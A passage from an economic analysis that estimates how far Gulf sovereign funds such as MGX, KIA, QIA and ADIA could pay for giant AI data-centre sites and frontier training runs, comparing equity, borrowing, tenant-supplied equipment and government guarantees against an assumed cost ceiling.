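The funds invest heavily in AI but spread the money across many companies and countries. MGX, Abu Dhabi's specialist AI investor, raised $49 billion for its first fund in July 2026. It aims to hold more than $100 billion of assets across the AI industry, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. If MGX put the full $49 billion into one campus, the money would pay for about 1.3 GW, or 15 percent of the ceiling.

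MGX is unlikely to pay for a site at the ceiling. Nagraj (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* that the fund drew interest from investors in North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf. Outside investors expect a commercial return and usually want their money spread over several investments. Raising capital from them gives MGX more to spend but less freedom to accept losses for a national aim. MGX is also working with Nvidia on a large AI campus in France.

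Kuwait's investments are smaller. The Times Kuwait reported that KIA put about $3 billion into AI and $6 billion into other digital businesses over five years. In June it joined Nvidia, the private equity firm KKR and the American electricity company Vistra to launch Helix Digital Infrastructure, with total commitments of more than $10 billion, according to TradeArabia's *Kuwait fund joins NVIDIA, KKR and Vistra*. KIA's share is unclear. Even the full $10 billion would pay for only about 260 MW of capacity, including chips, and Vistra's involvement suggests that much of that capacity will be in the United States.

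QIA has divided its commitments between Qatar and other countries. In September 2025 it agreed a data centre partnership of more than $3 billion with Blue Owl, a US investment firm. In December its AI company, Qai, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and some foreign markets. The entire $20 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt, and only part of it is meant for Qatar. The partners do not seem to have said how much they have spent since the war began.

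The Gulf funds are also buying shares in the companies that train the largest models. MGX took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, and Anthropic said it would use the money to expand its computing capacity (Fortune, 2026). Gulf funds invested in xAI earlier in the year. In November, regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026).

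Gulf funds' investments in the United States don't enlarge a campus in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but they could increase the amount spent on the world's largest site. If a developer in Texas borrowed 70 percent of the money for a $320 billion site, it would need $96 billion from shareholders. At the pace forecast for this year, Gulf funds will invest about $65 billion a year in the United States across all industries. All of that money for a year and a half would cover the shareholders' part. An American site needs no export licence for its chips and is out of range of Iranian missiles, and its owner can sell shares to other investors if the Gulf funds pull out. If Gulf wealth helps pay for a site above the ceiling, that site therefore seems more likely to be in the United States.

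In that case the host country's GDP would not matter, as the argument for the funds implies, but US GDP still would. Gulf money would add to what American companies and lenders were willing to spend on the same site, and those companies would still decide its size.

### Borrowing and outside partners

A Gulf state could also reduce its share of a site at home. The table shows the state's share of an assumed $320 billion, spread over four years, against the $1.8 trillion in ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad.

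| Source of the money | Gulf state's part | Per year | Share of Abu Dhabi's three funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds pay for everything | $320 billion | $80 billion | 18% |
| Lenders provide 70 percent | $96 billion | $24 billion | 5.4% |
| Tenants bring the servers and networks | $101 billion | $25 billion | 5.7% |
| Tenants bring the equipment and lenders provide 70 percent of the rest | $30 billion | $8 billion | 1.7% |

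Borrowing makes the yearly sums manageable, since $24 billion is a third of the UAE's pre-war current-account surplus and well below what Mubadala invests in a year. But $224 billion of loans would be hard to find. That is about 85 times the credit that Khazna obtained from two Abu Dhabi banks in 2025. Much of it would have to come from foreign lenders, who would be relying on chips that lose most of their value within a few years.

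Lenders would want either tenants with long contracts or a government guarantee. At the yearly cost Epoch AI gives for a typical American data centre, tenants would have to pay about $71 billion a year for 8.4 GW. No contracts close to that size have been announced for any Gulf campus.

A guarantee would put the risk back on the state. Before the war, the IMF expected UAE government debt, including debt the governments guarantee, to be about $195 billion in 2026. Another $224 billion for one site would more than double that debt, raising it from 29 to 63 percent of the latest GDP figure. Many rich countries owe a larger share of their GDP, and Abu Dhabi's savings would reassure lenders.

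Tenants who bring their own chips would help even more, because they would pay two thirds of the cost and bear most of the risk that the equipment becomes obsolete. Oracle or another American company may already be doing this on a small scale in the first phase of Stargate UAE. If tenants supplied the equipment and loans covered part of the rest, the Gulf state would need only about $30 billion for a site at the ceiling, less than the full cost of a single gigawatt.

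Sharing the cost with tenants is financially the easiest way to exceed the ceiling on site cost in the Gulf, but it fits worst with the original argument. About $219 billion would come from the tenants, mostly American companies answerable to shareholders. They would build on this scale only if they expected enough revenue, and they could build in the United States instead. The size of the site would depend on the same commercial limits that the ceiling is meant to capture, and a Gulf ruler's willingness to lose money would affect only the smaller part of the bill.

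### Why the same money falls short of the run-cost ceiling

None of these ways of paying would bring a single training run near the ceiling. A 100-day run on every chip at a $320 billion site would cost about $23 billion. A 100-day run at the ceiling would need 118 GW, which would cost about $4.5 trillion to build, more than the five funds own in total. A year-long run at the ceiling would need less capacity, but building it would still cost $1.2 trillion, more than any one of the funds holds and about two thirds of the combined assets of Abu Dhabi's three funds.

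Loans are less useful for a training run than for a site. If the owner of a site defaults, the lender can take the buildings and chips and rent them to someone else. A training run leaves behind only a model, and nobody can be sure beforehand what it will be worth. Borrowing could help to build the computers, but the developer would still need shareholders or revenue to pay for the run.

A fund could rent the computers instead of buying them. ADIA has enough assets to pay $320 billion for one run, but it would be spending 29 percent of them on something that might fail. Outside partners could share that loss. Raising the full sum would take about five funding rounds the size of Anthropic's in May. Even with the money, the renter would have to find 118 GW of suitable chips that were free at the same time and connected well enough to work on one model. That is about 14 times the capacity of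 a site at the ceiling, and more than ten times everything the UAE and Humain have announced together.
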